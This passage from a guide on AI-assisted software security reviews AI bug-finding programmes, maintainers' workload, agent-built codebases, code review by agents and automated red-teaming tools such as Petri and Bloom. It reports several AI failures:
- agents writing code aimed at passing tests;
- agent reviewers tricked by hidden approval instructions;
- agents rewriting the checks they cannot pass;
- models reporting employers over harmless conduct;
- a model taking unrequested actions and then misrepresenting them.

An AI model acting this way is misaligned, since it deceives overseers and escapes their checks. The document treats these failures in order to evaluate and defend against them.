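| Reproduction | Run the input again on a clean copy and shrink it | Decide whether the harness misused the code |
| Removing duplicates | Group crashes that occur at the same place | Recognise one cause behind different crashes |
| Severity | Apply a rule based on the type of error | Judge whether an attacker could reach the fault, and what it would cost |
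| Disclosure | Draft the report | Send it privately and answer the maintainers' questions |
| Patch | Propose a fix and run the tests | Confirm that the fix removes the cause and breaks nothing else |
| Release | Build and test the new version | Decide when to ship it, and get users to install it |

Grouping crashes by where they occur can overcount or undercount bugs. One faulty length check can cause crashes in ten places, and two unrelated bugs can crash in the same copying function. Even a well-funded program can miss duplicates. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered three of its published totals in November after discovering that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of others.

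Severity ratings are easier to automate for a team that fixes its own code. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if normal browsing can trigger it and the sanitizer reports one of certain memory errors, usually without investigating whether an attacker could exploit it. This overrates some bugs, but it leaves more time for fixing bugs and avoids dismissing one that turns out to be exploitable.

The disclosure step applies when the faulty code belongs to someone else. By convention, the finder tells the maintainers privately and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

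### Project Glasswing

The largest published record of these steps comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports results up to 22 May. The model had flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but agreed that only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. The 90.6% comes from findings the model rated high or critical, so it is weak evidence about the other 17,000 or so.

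Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed bugs. Patching a serious bug took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for bugs of every severity on the same day. Anthropic (2026) gives the latest ones on its dashboard:

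| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Over the 23 weeks between those dates, the totals rose by roughly 640 suspected vulnerabilities, 150 reports and 23 patches a week. If patching continued at that rate and Anthropic reported nothing more, clearing the 4,458 unpatched reports would take nearly four years.

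By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, or 17% of the total, and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. But 3,225 of the 5,087 reports, almost two-thirds, went straight to maintainers without it, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The maintainers who received these reports had to decide whether the bugs were real as well as fix them.

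### Doubts about the data

The security writer Bruce Schneier was unconvinced by the May figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he accepted that the project was finding many vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous, but wrote, "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand." Almost nobody had patched the bugs, and Anthropic was asking readers to trust it without seeing the details.

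Anthropic had offered three explanations for the low number of patches: the 90-day window had only just begun, some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The November figures make the first explanation much weaker. Even if all 629 patches were for bugs reported by 22 May, 967 of the 1,596 reports made by then would still have no known patch more than five months later. Some of those reports will have been duplicates and maintainers will have fixed others quietly, but overload probably accounts for a large share.

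While the details of a finding are still secret, Anthropic publishes a hash of them, a short code computed from the full text. When it later releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they haven't changed since the hash was published. A matching hash doesn't prove that the bug was real or serious, and outsiders can judge that only after the details appear.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed the public ledger after about five months. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information. At that point the dashboard listed 421 patched findings and the ledger listed 202, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts. In 18 cases, somebody had patched the bug before Anthropic reported it. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity,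 while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

People disagree about what counts as a good finding, which matters to anyone relying on a tool's advertised precision. Anthropic's 94.2% includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers will probably never fix. The security team for curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, counts only vulnerabilities it has confirmed itself. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, says these make up 15 to 16% of the reports curl receives, almost all of which people now prepare with AI.

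| What counts as a good finding | Which findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is real, even if known or not worth fixing | Reviewed by outside firms for Anthropic, to November | 94.2% |
| Reviewers also rate it high or critical | Rated high or critical by Claude, in Anthropic's May figures | 62.4% |
| The maintainers rate it high or critical | Rated by both Claude and the maintainers, in Garrity's review | 51.3% |
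| The project confirms a vulnerability | Reports to curl from anybody, according to Stenberg | 15–16% |

The rows describe different sets of findings, so we can't tell from them how much of the drop comes from the definition alone. One small case comes closer to showing this. In May, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a Mythos scan of curl that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the security team spent several hours on them and kept one as a vulnerability, rated low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned.

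### Too many false reports, then too many true ones

Maintainers have complained about AI bug reports for years, but the complaint has changed. In 2025, curl's problem was reports of invented bugs. Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) show that the faulty function in one report did not exist and the crash never happened. The project ended its rewards for bug reports on 1 February 2026 to stop the flood of submissions.

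The false reports had largely disappeared by April, when Stenberg wrote that they were no longer a problem. But the number of reports kept rising. In May curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). The reports were long, detailed and mostly credible, and Stenberg was working longer hours than ever.

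Better models reduce overload from false reports but increase it from real ones. A false report needs no more work once somebody rejects it, but a real bug still has to be fixed. Suppose a maintainer receives 20 reports a week, rejects a false one in half an hour, and takes six hours to assess a real one and release a fix. If one report is real, the week's reports take 15.5 hours. If 18 are real, they take 109 hours, about seven times as long.

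That extra work makes the software safer, unlike time spent on false reports. The bugs were already there, and attackers can use the same tools to find them. Maintainers can also leave minor bugs for later. But a project that judges its tools only by precision will not expect the increase in work.

Some projects still receive poor submissions. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. In projects with more than 50 contributors, respondents estimated that almost a third of proposed code changes were low-quality or AI-generated. This figure covers code changes, not security reports, and it combines low-quality changes with AI-generated ones, some of which may be good.

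Private companies can create the same overload. Stenberg's slides quote Contrast Security, a vendor of security tools, on an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of fixing any bugs.

### Mozilla and curl

Mozilla has the staff to deal with true findings. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of them, and Mozilla rated 180 of those high severity. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others sorted findings, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla's engineers still describe long days over several months.

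Mozilla had other advantages besides paid staff. The people running the search worked closely with the engineers who received the bugs, and adjusted the system when it sent them poor ones. Mozilla also controls its own releases. A company that scans its own software is in a similar position. Anthropic reports that businesses used its Claude Security product to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and attributes much of the speed to the businesses fixing their own code. SecurityWeek notes that a person still has to approve each fix before deployment.

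Curl has a small team, and anyone can send it a report. After Mythos found a single vulnerability in curl in May, other people kept looking, and SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the next release fixed 18. The maintainers then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the break as "fine". The maintainers rested and worked on features they had neglected, and there were no emergencies.

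A pause doesn't remove the bugs, though. The release planned for 14 October had 22 vulnerabilities to fix. The curl team rated one of them high, a level it had assigned only twice since 2021, and brought the release forward by a few weeks because of it. If that report had arrived at the start of July, the maintainers might not have read it for a month.

Maintainers disagree about whether assessing a report or fixing the bug takes more work. Stenberg says that assessing a curl report takes hours to days and that the fix is usually quick. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, says that fixing is the hard part. Netty took part in a trial in which other people had already checked the findings, which may explain some of the difference.

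In that trial, GitHub and its owner Microsoft sorted the findings for six open-source projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the sorting reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports. According to a Taiwanese news article, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), seven researchers reproduced the bugs and worked out fixes, and the team spent about two days per project on manual checks. The article also reports that by 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release.

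That means 56% were fixed, compared with 12% of the bugs Anthropic had reported. The comparison favors the trial, because its six projects were all among those GitHub already funds, while Anthropic's reports went to 680 projects of every kind. Still, a maintainer who gets a confirmed bug with a proposed fix has less to do. A maintainer of ImageMagick, another of the six, said just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour.

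At two days per project and an average of 16 or 17 reports each, checking took about an hour per report if one researcher did it, or nearly seven person-hours if all seven worked on it full time. This includes the time spent rejecting raw findings that never became reports. Money for more AI would not pay for those hours directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million to help secure open-source software, but in credits for using Claude. The credits can be used to produce draft patches, which people still have to review.

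The file service's team should require a reproducing input and a proposed fix with every finding before a person sees it, and start a new scan only when the fixes from the last one are nearly done. Because the team owns the code and will fix most memory errors anyway, it can also use Mozilla's severity rule.

### Faults that don't crash

A clean fuzzing result is no evidence that the program's output was right unless somebody has added properties for the harness to check or a second version of the program to compare outputs with.

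Some of the worst vulnerabilities in Anthropic's list don't cause a crash, so a fuzzer looking for crashes would have missed them. The encryption library wolfSSL accepted forged certificates, which would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. A flaw in Rocket.Chat, a messaging system, let outsiders skip authentication and gain administrator rights.

Models can find such faults because they use more than the code. Stenberg says that AI tools detect when code contradicts its comments and can use the rules of the protocols that curl implements. In effect, the model infers a specification and checks the program against it. When the inference is wrong, as it was for the three documented limitations in curl, only somebody who knows what the developers intended can reject the finding. Memory errors seldom need that judgment, but a larger share of findings will need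 it as searches move from crashes to wrong behavior.

Better design can reduce the number of findings that people have to sort. In recent years, outside researchers escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behavior. Mozilla made the prototypes in its privileged process unchangeable by default instead of fixing each escape route separately. When its engineers read the logs of the AI search, they found many attempts at the same kind of escape. All of them had failed, so nobody had to triage them.

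## Design review: what can become a rule and what needs a reader

Mozilla's engineers could block a whole class of sandbox escapes because they knew how Firefox's parts fit together. When agents build most of a program, there may be nobody who knows this, and the reasons for the design may have been lost when the agents' sessions ended. A design review then has to start by writing down the design.

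### Reviewing the design of an AI-built system

The file service's team should ask for four documents:

- A component map lists the parts of the service and says which may call which.
- A data-flow description follows a customer's file from upload to deletion, including its thumbnails, search entries and backups.
- A list of trust boundaries marks each place where a component receives something from a source it shouldn't trust. The chat assistant has one wherever it reads an uploaded file, because the text could contain instructions meant for the assistant.
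- A decision record gives each important choice, the alternatives, and the reasons for rejecting them.

Agents can draft the first three from the code. They should write the decision record as they work, since an agent that writes it afterwards has to guess at the reasons.

| Document | A question to ask | How to check it against the code |
|---|---|---|
| Component map | Which components can delete a file, and do they all need to? | Have a tool list the actual calls between components, and compare |
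| Data flows | Where do copies remain after a customer deletes a file? | Upload a file containing a unique phrase, delete it, and search every database, index and log |
| Trust boundaries | What does the service check when a request crosses this boundary? | Send a request for another customer's file across each one |
| Decision record | What would make the team change this decision? | Pick five decisions and find the code that carries out each |

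The review itself can go as follows:

1. Write down the few promises the design must keep, such as "no customer can read another's files".
2. For each promise, ask which component keeps it, and what happens if that component fails halfway through its work.
3. Ask what would change with ten times the customers.
4. Run the checks in the last column of the table.
5. Turn each objection into a fix, an automatic rule or a risk that somebody accepts by name.

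Two people might spend a day each on this for a 40,000-line service, against 200 hours to read the code.

The documents go out of date as agents keep changing the code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI deals with this. Automatic checks confirm that the documents are current and correctly linked, and an agent regularly looks for passages that no longer match the code and proposes corrections. The team first put all its guidance in one large file, but the file went stale and left agents less room for the task, so the team replaced it with an index of about 100 lines that points to the other documents.

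Automatically correcting documents to match the code can hide design violations. Suppose the component map lists the storage component as the only one that deletes files, but an agent finds that the thumbnail code deletes them too. If the agent updates the map, the documents match the code again and nobody learns that the code broke the design. When a document states a promise like this one, a person should decide whether the document or the code is wrong.

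### A million lines without required human review

The OpenAI team started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and decided that people would write none of the code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the product, its tests and its documentation. Five months later the repository had about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 changes. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of people at OpenAI used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

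Engineers could review a change but didn't have to, and agents did almost all the reviewing. Three engineers working full-time for five months have about 2,600 hours between them, roughly half the time it would take to read a million lines once.

The team relied instead on a strict design that software could enforce. Each area of the product had six layers, from data types to the user interface, and code could depend on other layers in only one direction. Linters, programs that check source code against rules, rejected any change that broke this pattern.

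Many of the rules began when an engineer objected to something in a review or a user reported a bug. The team first added the lesson to the documentation and, if that wasn't enough, turned it into a linter rule. The rule's error message included instructions for fixing the problem, so the agent could correct its own work without asking anyone.

For example, a reviewer at the file service might object that the thumbnail code deletes files directly. A rule could reject any deletion outside the storage component, with a message naming the function to call instead. If the rule takes two hours to write and saves a reviewer three minutes per change, it saves as much time as it took to write after 40 changes, or about four days at the OpenAI team's early pace of about ten changes a day.

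Before it had enough of these rules, the team spent every Friday, or 20% of the week, cleaning up what it called "AI slop". Codex copies patterns it finds in the code, including bad ones, so they spread. Lopopolo says the Friday clean-ups didn't scale. If poor code grows in proportion to output, cleaning up would take two days a week when output doubles and the whole week when it grows fivefold. The team wrote down its principles, such as using shared utilities instead of many private copies. Agents now look for violations on a regular schedule and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

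As the agents produced more code, human testing became the bottleneck. The team then let Codex start its own copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser, and read its logs and performance measurements. This let Codex reproduce a bug, fix it and record a video of the result. It could also work towards measurable requirements, such as the service starting in under 800 milliseconds. People still set priorities, turned users' complaints into acceptance criteria and judged whether the results were right.

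Not every objection can become a rule:

| Objection in a design review | What can handle it afterwards |
|---|---|
| The thumbnail code deletes files directly | A linter rule |
| Three components each have their own code for retrying an upload | An agent that searches for duplicates, once a person has chosen which version to keep |
| Restoring a file loses its sharing settings | A property test, once somebody has decided that restoring should keep them |
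| Shared folders don't need a separate database | A reader, because the answer depends on what the company plans to build next |

The team also let most changes through with few compulsory checks, reasoning that mistakes were easy to correct and waiting would slow the work too much. That approach is reasonable for an internal tool, but not for the file service's code that deletes customers' files, where a mistake may be impossible to correct.

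Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the design of a fully agent-written system will stay coherent over years, or where human judgment helps most. The experiment lasted five months, which is too short to tell. *Harness Engineering* (Böckeler, 2026) points out that OpenAI benefits if the experiment looks successful, and that the account focuses on keeping the code maintainable and lacks verification of what the product does. The criticism about verification is a little too strong, since Codex did operate the application to test its fixes. But Lopopolo gives no figures for bugs or failures, so the experiment is good evidence that a small team can keep agents productive and much weaker evidence that the product works well.

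### What passing tests leave out

Reading a design can reveal weaknesses that its tests don't. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler framework, studied the code and design documents of the C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) describes a competent textbook design, much like what a strong team of undergraduates might build. The agents laid out the basic structure in their first major change and kept it coherent across the system.

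But several of the choices seemed aimed at passing the tests, where a human designer would have built something more general. Lattner concluded that the compiler would not generalise well beyond its test suite, and found support in its list of reported bugs. The compiler also often got Regehr's random programs wrong, which also supports Lattner's conclusion. An expert reader could see from the design where the compiler was likely to fail, without finding each failing program.

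Lattner also found nothing new in the design and suggests that models tend to reproduce the accumulated practice of a field. If so, a reviewer can probably go quickly through the parts of the file service that resemble other file services and spend longer on the parts that differ.

Two studies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how often code changes pass the tests but aren't good enough for a project to accept. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from two open-source projects, including the property-testing tool Hypothesis. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and found that none could be merged without further work.

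Four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one still got the main function wrong. The reviewers estimated that changes that passed would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole task. Four changes is a very small sample, though, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers.

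The later study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is stronger. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, without being told who or what had written them. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in the second half of 2025. Nearly all the changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

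The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used that figure as the baseline, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. On this adjusted scale, acceptance averaged about 24 percentage points below the test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Some rejections were about style, but some changes broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

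These numbers probably overstate the gap for a team using agents today. The models are more than a year old, and they had one attempt, without the chance to respond to comments that human contributors normally get. METR expects better instructions to fix many of the problems. Experienced maintainers also approved only 68% of the changes their own projects had accepted, so a single reviewer's verdict is unreliable.

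Tests written for one particular change can also be so strict that they reject other valid solutions, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. In METR's small check for this problem, the tests had rejected an acceptable change for one of 27 issues.

### FrontierCode: turning maintainers' judgment into criteria

FrontierCode is a benchmark that tries to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. Its developer, Cognition, sells a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet to be acceptable. The others cover qualities such as readability.

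All grading is automated. The system runs ordinary tests, limits which files a change may touch, and runs the agent's own tests on the old code. Those tests should fail there, because a test that passes both before and after a bug fix doesn't check the fix. A model grades things like whether the code follows the project's conventions.

One task shows how a change can work correctly but be poorly designed. It asks for a single function that handles every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the right text, but if a developer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of that warning will go there. Testing the current output can't detect this flaw, which Lu and colleagues treat as a blocker.

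Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version that appeared in October, adds "thoroughness" criteria for things an agent should infer, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the request didn't mention. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
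|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the newer version. An acceptable change can still lose points for its style, so these averages are not the share of changes that maintainers would accept, but they do show that the best current models often miss unstated requirements. Similarly, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, none of six models met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

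FrontierCode also gives an idea of how much work it takes to automate a maintainer's judgment. Forty hours is far longer than anyone would spend reviewing one change, but the effort makes sense for a benchmark that will be used to test many models. A company should likewise save such effort for rules that apply to hundreds of future changes.

### Should agents replace human reviewers?

Some researchers think people should stop reading routine changes. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents can now meet every goal of code review at lower cost: finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of what is changing. It also argues that requiring people to approve code written by agents is a dead end, because reviewers can't keep up and so approve whatever looks plausible and passes the tests.

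This position paper presents no new data, and the benchmark scores it cites are its weaker support. The scores come mostly from tasks in the SWE-bench family, where METR found that passing the tests often isn't enough. They also measure how well agents write code, which is a different skill from reviewing it.

The evidence is stronger on the limits of human reviewers. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft that found reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and seldom catch deep logic errors. According to other work, developers at large companies spend 10 to 15% of their hours on review. Agents also find faults that human reviewers missed. While Cognition was preparing its tasks, an agent discovered a security vulnerability in code from one of the open-source projects. Agents can also read changes that nobody else would. Osmani reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, the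 company's review tool raised the share of internal changes getting a substantive review from 16% to 54%, though Anthropic sells the tool.

METR's maintainers, however, found changes that passed every test but didn't solve the problem, so careful human reading can catch more than style. But they were paid to review, with a bonus for quality, and a developer with 30 changes waiting may not read as carefully.

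A common reply to Monperrus is that one agent may overlook the mistakes another makes. Osmani describes a loop in which models write, review and approve the code, and confidently agree where they are all wrong, especially if they come from one family. Monperrus accepts the risk and recommends using several different models that also flag uncertainty.

Osmani cites an experiment in which an engineer ran four AI review tools on 146 real changes. Of the 617 places the tools flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool, so using two different tools finds more than using one. But if most of those flags were real problems, each tool missed most of what the others found, and all four together probably missed many more. The experiment can't show how many, because it counts only places that at least one tool flagged.

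A team can plant faults to measure how often two reviewing agents miss the same ones. Suppose it plants 50, and each agent misses 10. If their mistakes were independent, they would have about two misses in common (50 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they have eight in common, the second agent adds little protection, and the team should try a different model or a person instead.

Agent reviewers can also be tricked, as Monperrus concedes. Someone who submits a change can hide instructions in a comment or a name that tell the agent to approve it. No complete defence exists, so a project that accepts changes from strangers shouldn't let an agent make the final decision on them.

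The loss of knowledge is harder to measure. When a person writes code, at least one person understands why it was written that way. An agent's reasoning usually disappears once the change is finished. Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Monperrus answers that agents can write explanations on demand, and that pair programming and mentoring can replace the conversations that review used to prompt.

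But the research Monperrus cites to show that reviewers miss deep bugs also found that spreading knowledge was one of the main benefits of review. A team that drops human review could therefore lose that benefit. Explanations on request help only people who know what to ask. A simple test is to ask two team members to explain, without looking at the code, what happens when a machine fails halfway through an upload. If neither can, the team has lost knowledge it will need during a real failure, even if that knowledge is documented.

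Better models won't settle the question of who is responsible for a mistake. As Osmani puts it, nobody can page a model at three in the morning. Monperrus agrees that a named person must approve changes to regulated code, and also keeps human approval for high-risk changes and new design choices. He says coherent design depends more on design documents and dedicated design reviews than on reading each change. The two disagree less than the title of Monperrus's paper suggests, since Osmani also thinks the days of a person reading every line are over.

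Both would have people review changes according to risk. Suppose the file service's agents make 300 changes a week and each takes half an hour to review. Reading them all would take 150 hours a week, or nearly four people's full working time. If 20 of the changes affect deletion, permissions or a trust boundary, reading only those takes ten hours. The team should also read ten of the others, chosen at random, to check whether risky changes are being wrongly sorted as safe. That takes five more hours. It should also read every change to the linter rules and the tests, because an agent that can't satisfy a rule may rewrite it.

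## Automated red-teaming: deciding what to test and what counts as harm

A design review can show which files the file service's chat assistant can open, but not what the assistant will tell a customer. Its replies aren't written into the code, and the same question can get different answers on different days, so the company has to red-team the assistant to find out. Models can hold and grade thousands of test conversations overnight, but people still have to decide which failures to look for.

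### One test from start to finish

Suppose the assistant also answers billing questions. It may explain the refund policy, but only support staff can grant a refund, so it must not promise one. A single test goes as follows:

1. A person writes a seed, which is a short description of a situation: "A customer bought a year of storage by mistake and wants the money back."
2. The attacker model, or auditor, fills in the details. Its customer is Marta, a student who meant to buy one month. It writes her first message.
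3. The target, which is the model or product under test, replies. The assistant explains the policy and offers to contact support.
4. The auditor continues as Marta and adapts to each reply. Marta asks whether she can count on the money before her rent is due, and the assistant tells her it will arrive by Friday.
5. The grader compares the conversation with a written rule, gives it a score and explains why. Here it reports a promised refund.
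6. Software repeats this with other seeds and collects the scores in a report. A person reads the worst conversations and decides what to fix.

The rule in step 5 also comes from a person. If the assistant had told Marta that customers in her position usually get their money back, somebody would have had to decide whether that was a promise.

### Five decisions before the first run

| Decision | A possible answer for refunds |
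|---|---|
| Whose harm matters | First customers who rely on money they won't get, then the company |
| Which uses are in scope | Billing questions in every language the service supports |
| Where the policy draws the line | "You will get a refund" and "customers usually do" both break the rule, but explaining the policy doesn't |
| How severe each failure is | Serious if the customer has said they need the money, otherwise minor |
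| How realistic the scenarios must be | The assistant runs with its real instructions and a copy of the billing system |

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's red team, recommends starting with the harm and working backwards to the ways it could happen. It also recommends that testers imitate ordinary users as well as hostile ones, and suggests that the same harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it. That is clearly true of refunds. A customer who tricks the assistant into promising a refund knows not to rely on it, but an ordinary customer like Marta may count on the money and miss her rent.

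Setting the scope includes choosing which version to test. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), testing an early model without safeguards can reveal new risks, but not gaps in the safeguards. The file service should test the assistant exactly as customers will get it.

Deciding what counts as a violation is often the hardest part. The organisers of a public red-teaming event at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference had no standard definition of a flaw, so they counted any behaviour that significantly violated the model card, a document describing how the model should behave. Participants also had to show that their inputs were likely to produce the bad output repeatedly. Even with these rules, judges spent the whole weekend evaluating every report by hand, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University.

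Some cases will fall outside any policy written in advance. After a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI decides whether each example violates an existing policy or calls for a new one. The file service should therefore expect to revise its refund rule after the first batch of conversations and then regrade that batch.

Severity needs its own rule because graders usually score how clearly a behavior appears, not how much damage it does. For example, a firm promise of $3 and one of $3,000 could both score ten out of ten.

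### Petri: exploring many situations

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this kind of testing, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, the company handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

The person running Petri writes seeds, often a paragraph each, or picks them from Petri's library. The auditor invents the user, writes the target's instructions, simulates any tools the target calls, and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a full default run covers more than 170 seeds with up to 30 turns each and typically takes a few hours. The grader scores every conversation from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions, such as whether the target flatters the user, and cites the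 messages that support each score. The library covers general misbehavior, so the file service would have to write its own refund seeds.

Writing seeds takes real work. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the process:

- Brainstorm widely, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. Most of the time goes on this.
- Draft rough seeds, drop the unclear and redundant ones, and try the rest on a few models. Older models can be useful here because they misbehave more readily.
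- Read the conversations and revise any seed that the auditor handled badly. Vague seeds led auditors to invent implausible details, and adding specific names, places and background often fixed this.

Anthropic's internal audits use far more seeds. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of its method, describes 2,300 sessions per model, run from about 1,150 handwritten seeds. At 20 minutes each, the seeds would take about 380 hours to write, or nearly ten working weeks. But Anthropic can reuse them on the next model, just as the file service can rerun its refund seeds whenever it changes the model behind the assistant. The file service needs new seeds mainly when the assistant gains new abilities, such as sharing a customer's files.

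A team can also combine a few short phrases into many scenarios. The UK's AI Security Institute does this when it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Each scenario combines one setting for each of four factors, such as how much autonomy the model has (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). For refunds, the factors could be the customer's reason, the amount, the urgency and what support has already told them. With three settings for each factor, 12 short phrases produce 81 scenarios.

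The time people spend reading the results is harder to reduce. For the second version of Petri, Anthropic ran 181 seeds with each of two auditors, producing 362 conversations per target model. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 60 hours per model. Petri therefore picks out the most concerning conversations, and Anthropic says the tool is most valuable when people read transcripts carefully as well as tracking the scores.

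For example, in the first large run, which covered 14 models, some models playing company agents tried to expose apparent wrongdoing by their employer. In some scenarios the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. A whistleblowing score records that the model reported its employer, but a person has to recognise that reporting a company for this is absurd.

### Bloom: measuring one behavior

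Petri might reveal that the assistant sometimes promises refunds. To find out how often, the company could use Bloom, a tool for measuring a behavior that somebody has already chosen (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). Version 3 of Petri includes Bloom.

To use Bloom, a person describes the behavior, can add example conversations, and chooses the models and conversation length. Bloom then works in four stages. One agent interprets the description, another writes scenarios, a third plays them out with the target, and a grader scores the results. The main figure is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10.

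For their published results, Gupta and colleagues ran three suites of 100 conversations for each of four behaviors on each of 16 models, a total of 19,200 conversations. Designing, refining and generating the tests still took only a few days. The most hands-on part was generating a few samples and checking that they tested the intended behavior. The team also labelled 40 conversations by hand to check the grader.

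The number of conversations can exaggerate how much a run covers. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a suite of 50 conversations contains only ten distinct scenarios, each with four variations. A team should report the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of conversations.

Bloom is also unsuited to some questions. Its grader may not reliably judge whether code works or a task was completed. Bloom also simulates the target's tools, so it can't capture effects on real systems. To find out whether the assistant can issue a refund, the file service should test the billing system directly.

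### What people find and what automated runs find

Automated runs are better than human testers at volume and repetition. If a model promises a refund in one conversation out of 50, a tester who tries ten conversations will usually miss it. Long runs also reveal patterns across conversations. Anthropic noticed that Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned, but people had to read the transcripts to see the pattern.

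People are better than automated tools at noticing kinds of harm that nobody has listed. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe tests of how chatbots respond to grieving or suicidal users. Microsoft is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for what responses are acceptable. They think only people can answer some questions, such as whether a reply makes the reader uncomfortable. They also relied on specialists to judge content about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. In a test of a video-processing product, the serious fault was an outdated video component, which a tool that only sends prompts to the model would never examine.

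OpenAI found in 2024 that automated attackers tended either to repeat known attacks or to produce new ones that didn't work, so it trained an attacker with an extra reward for attacks that differed from its earlier ones.

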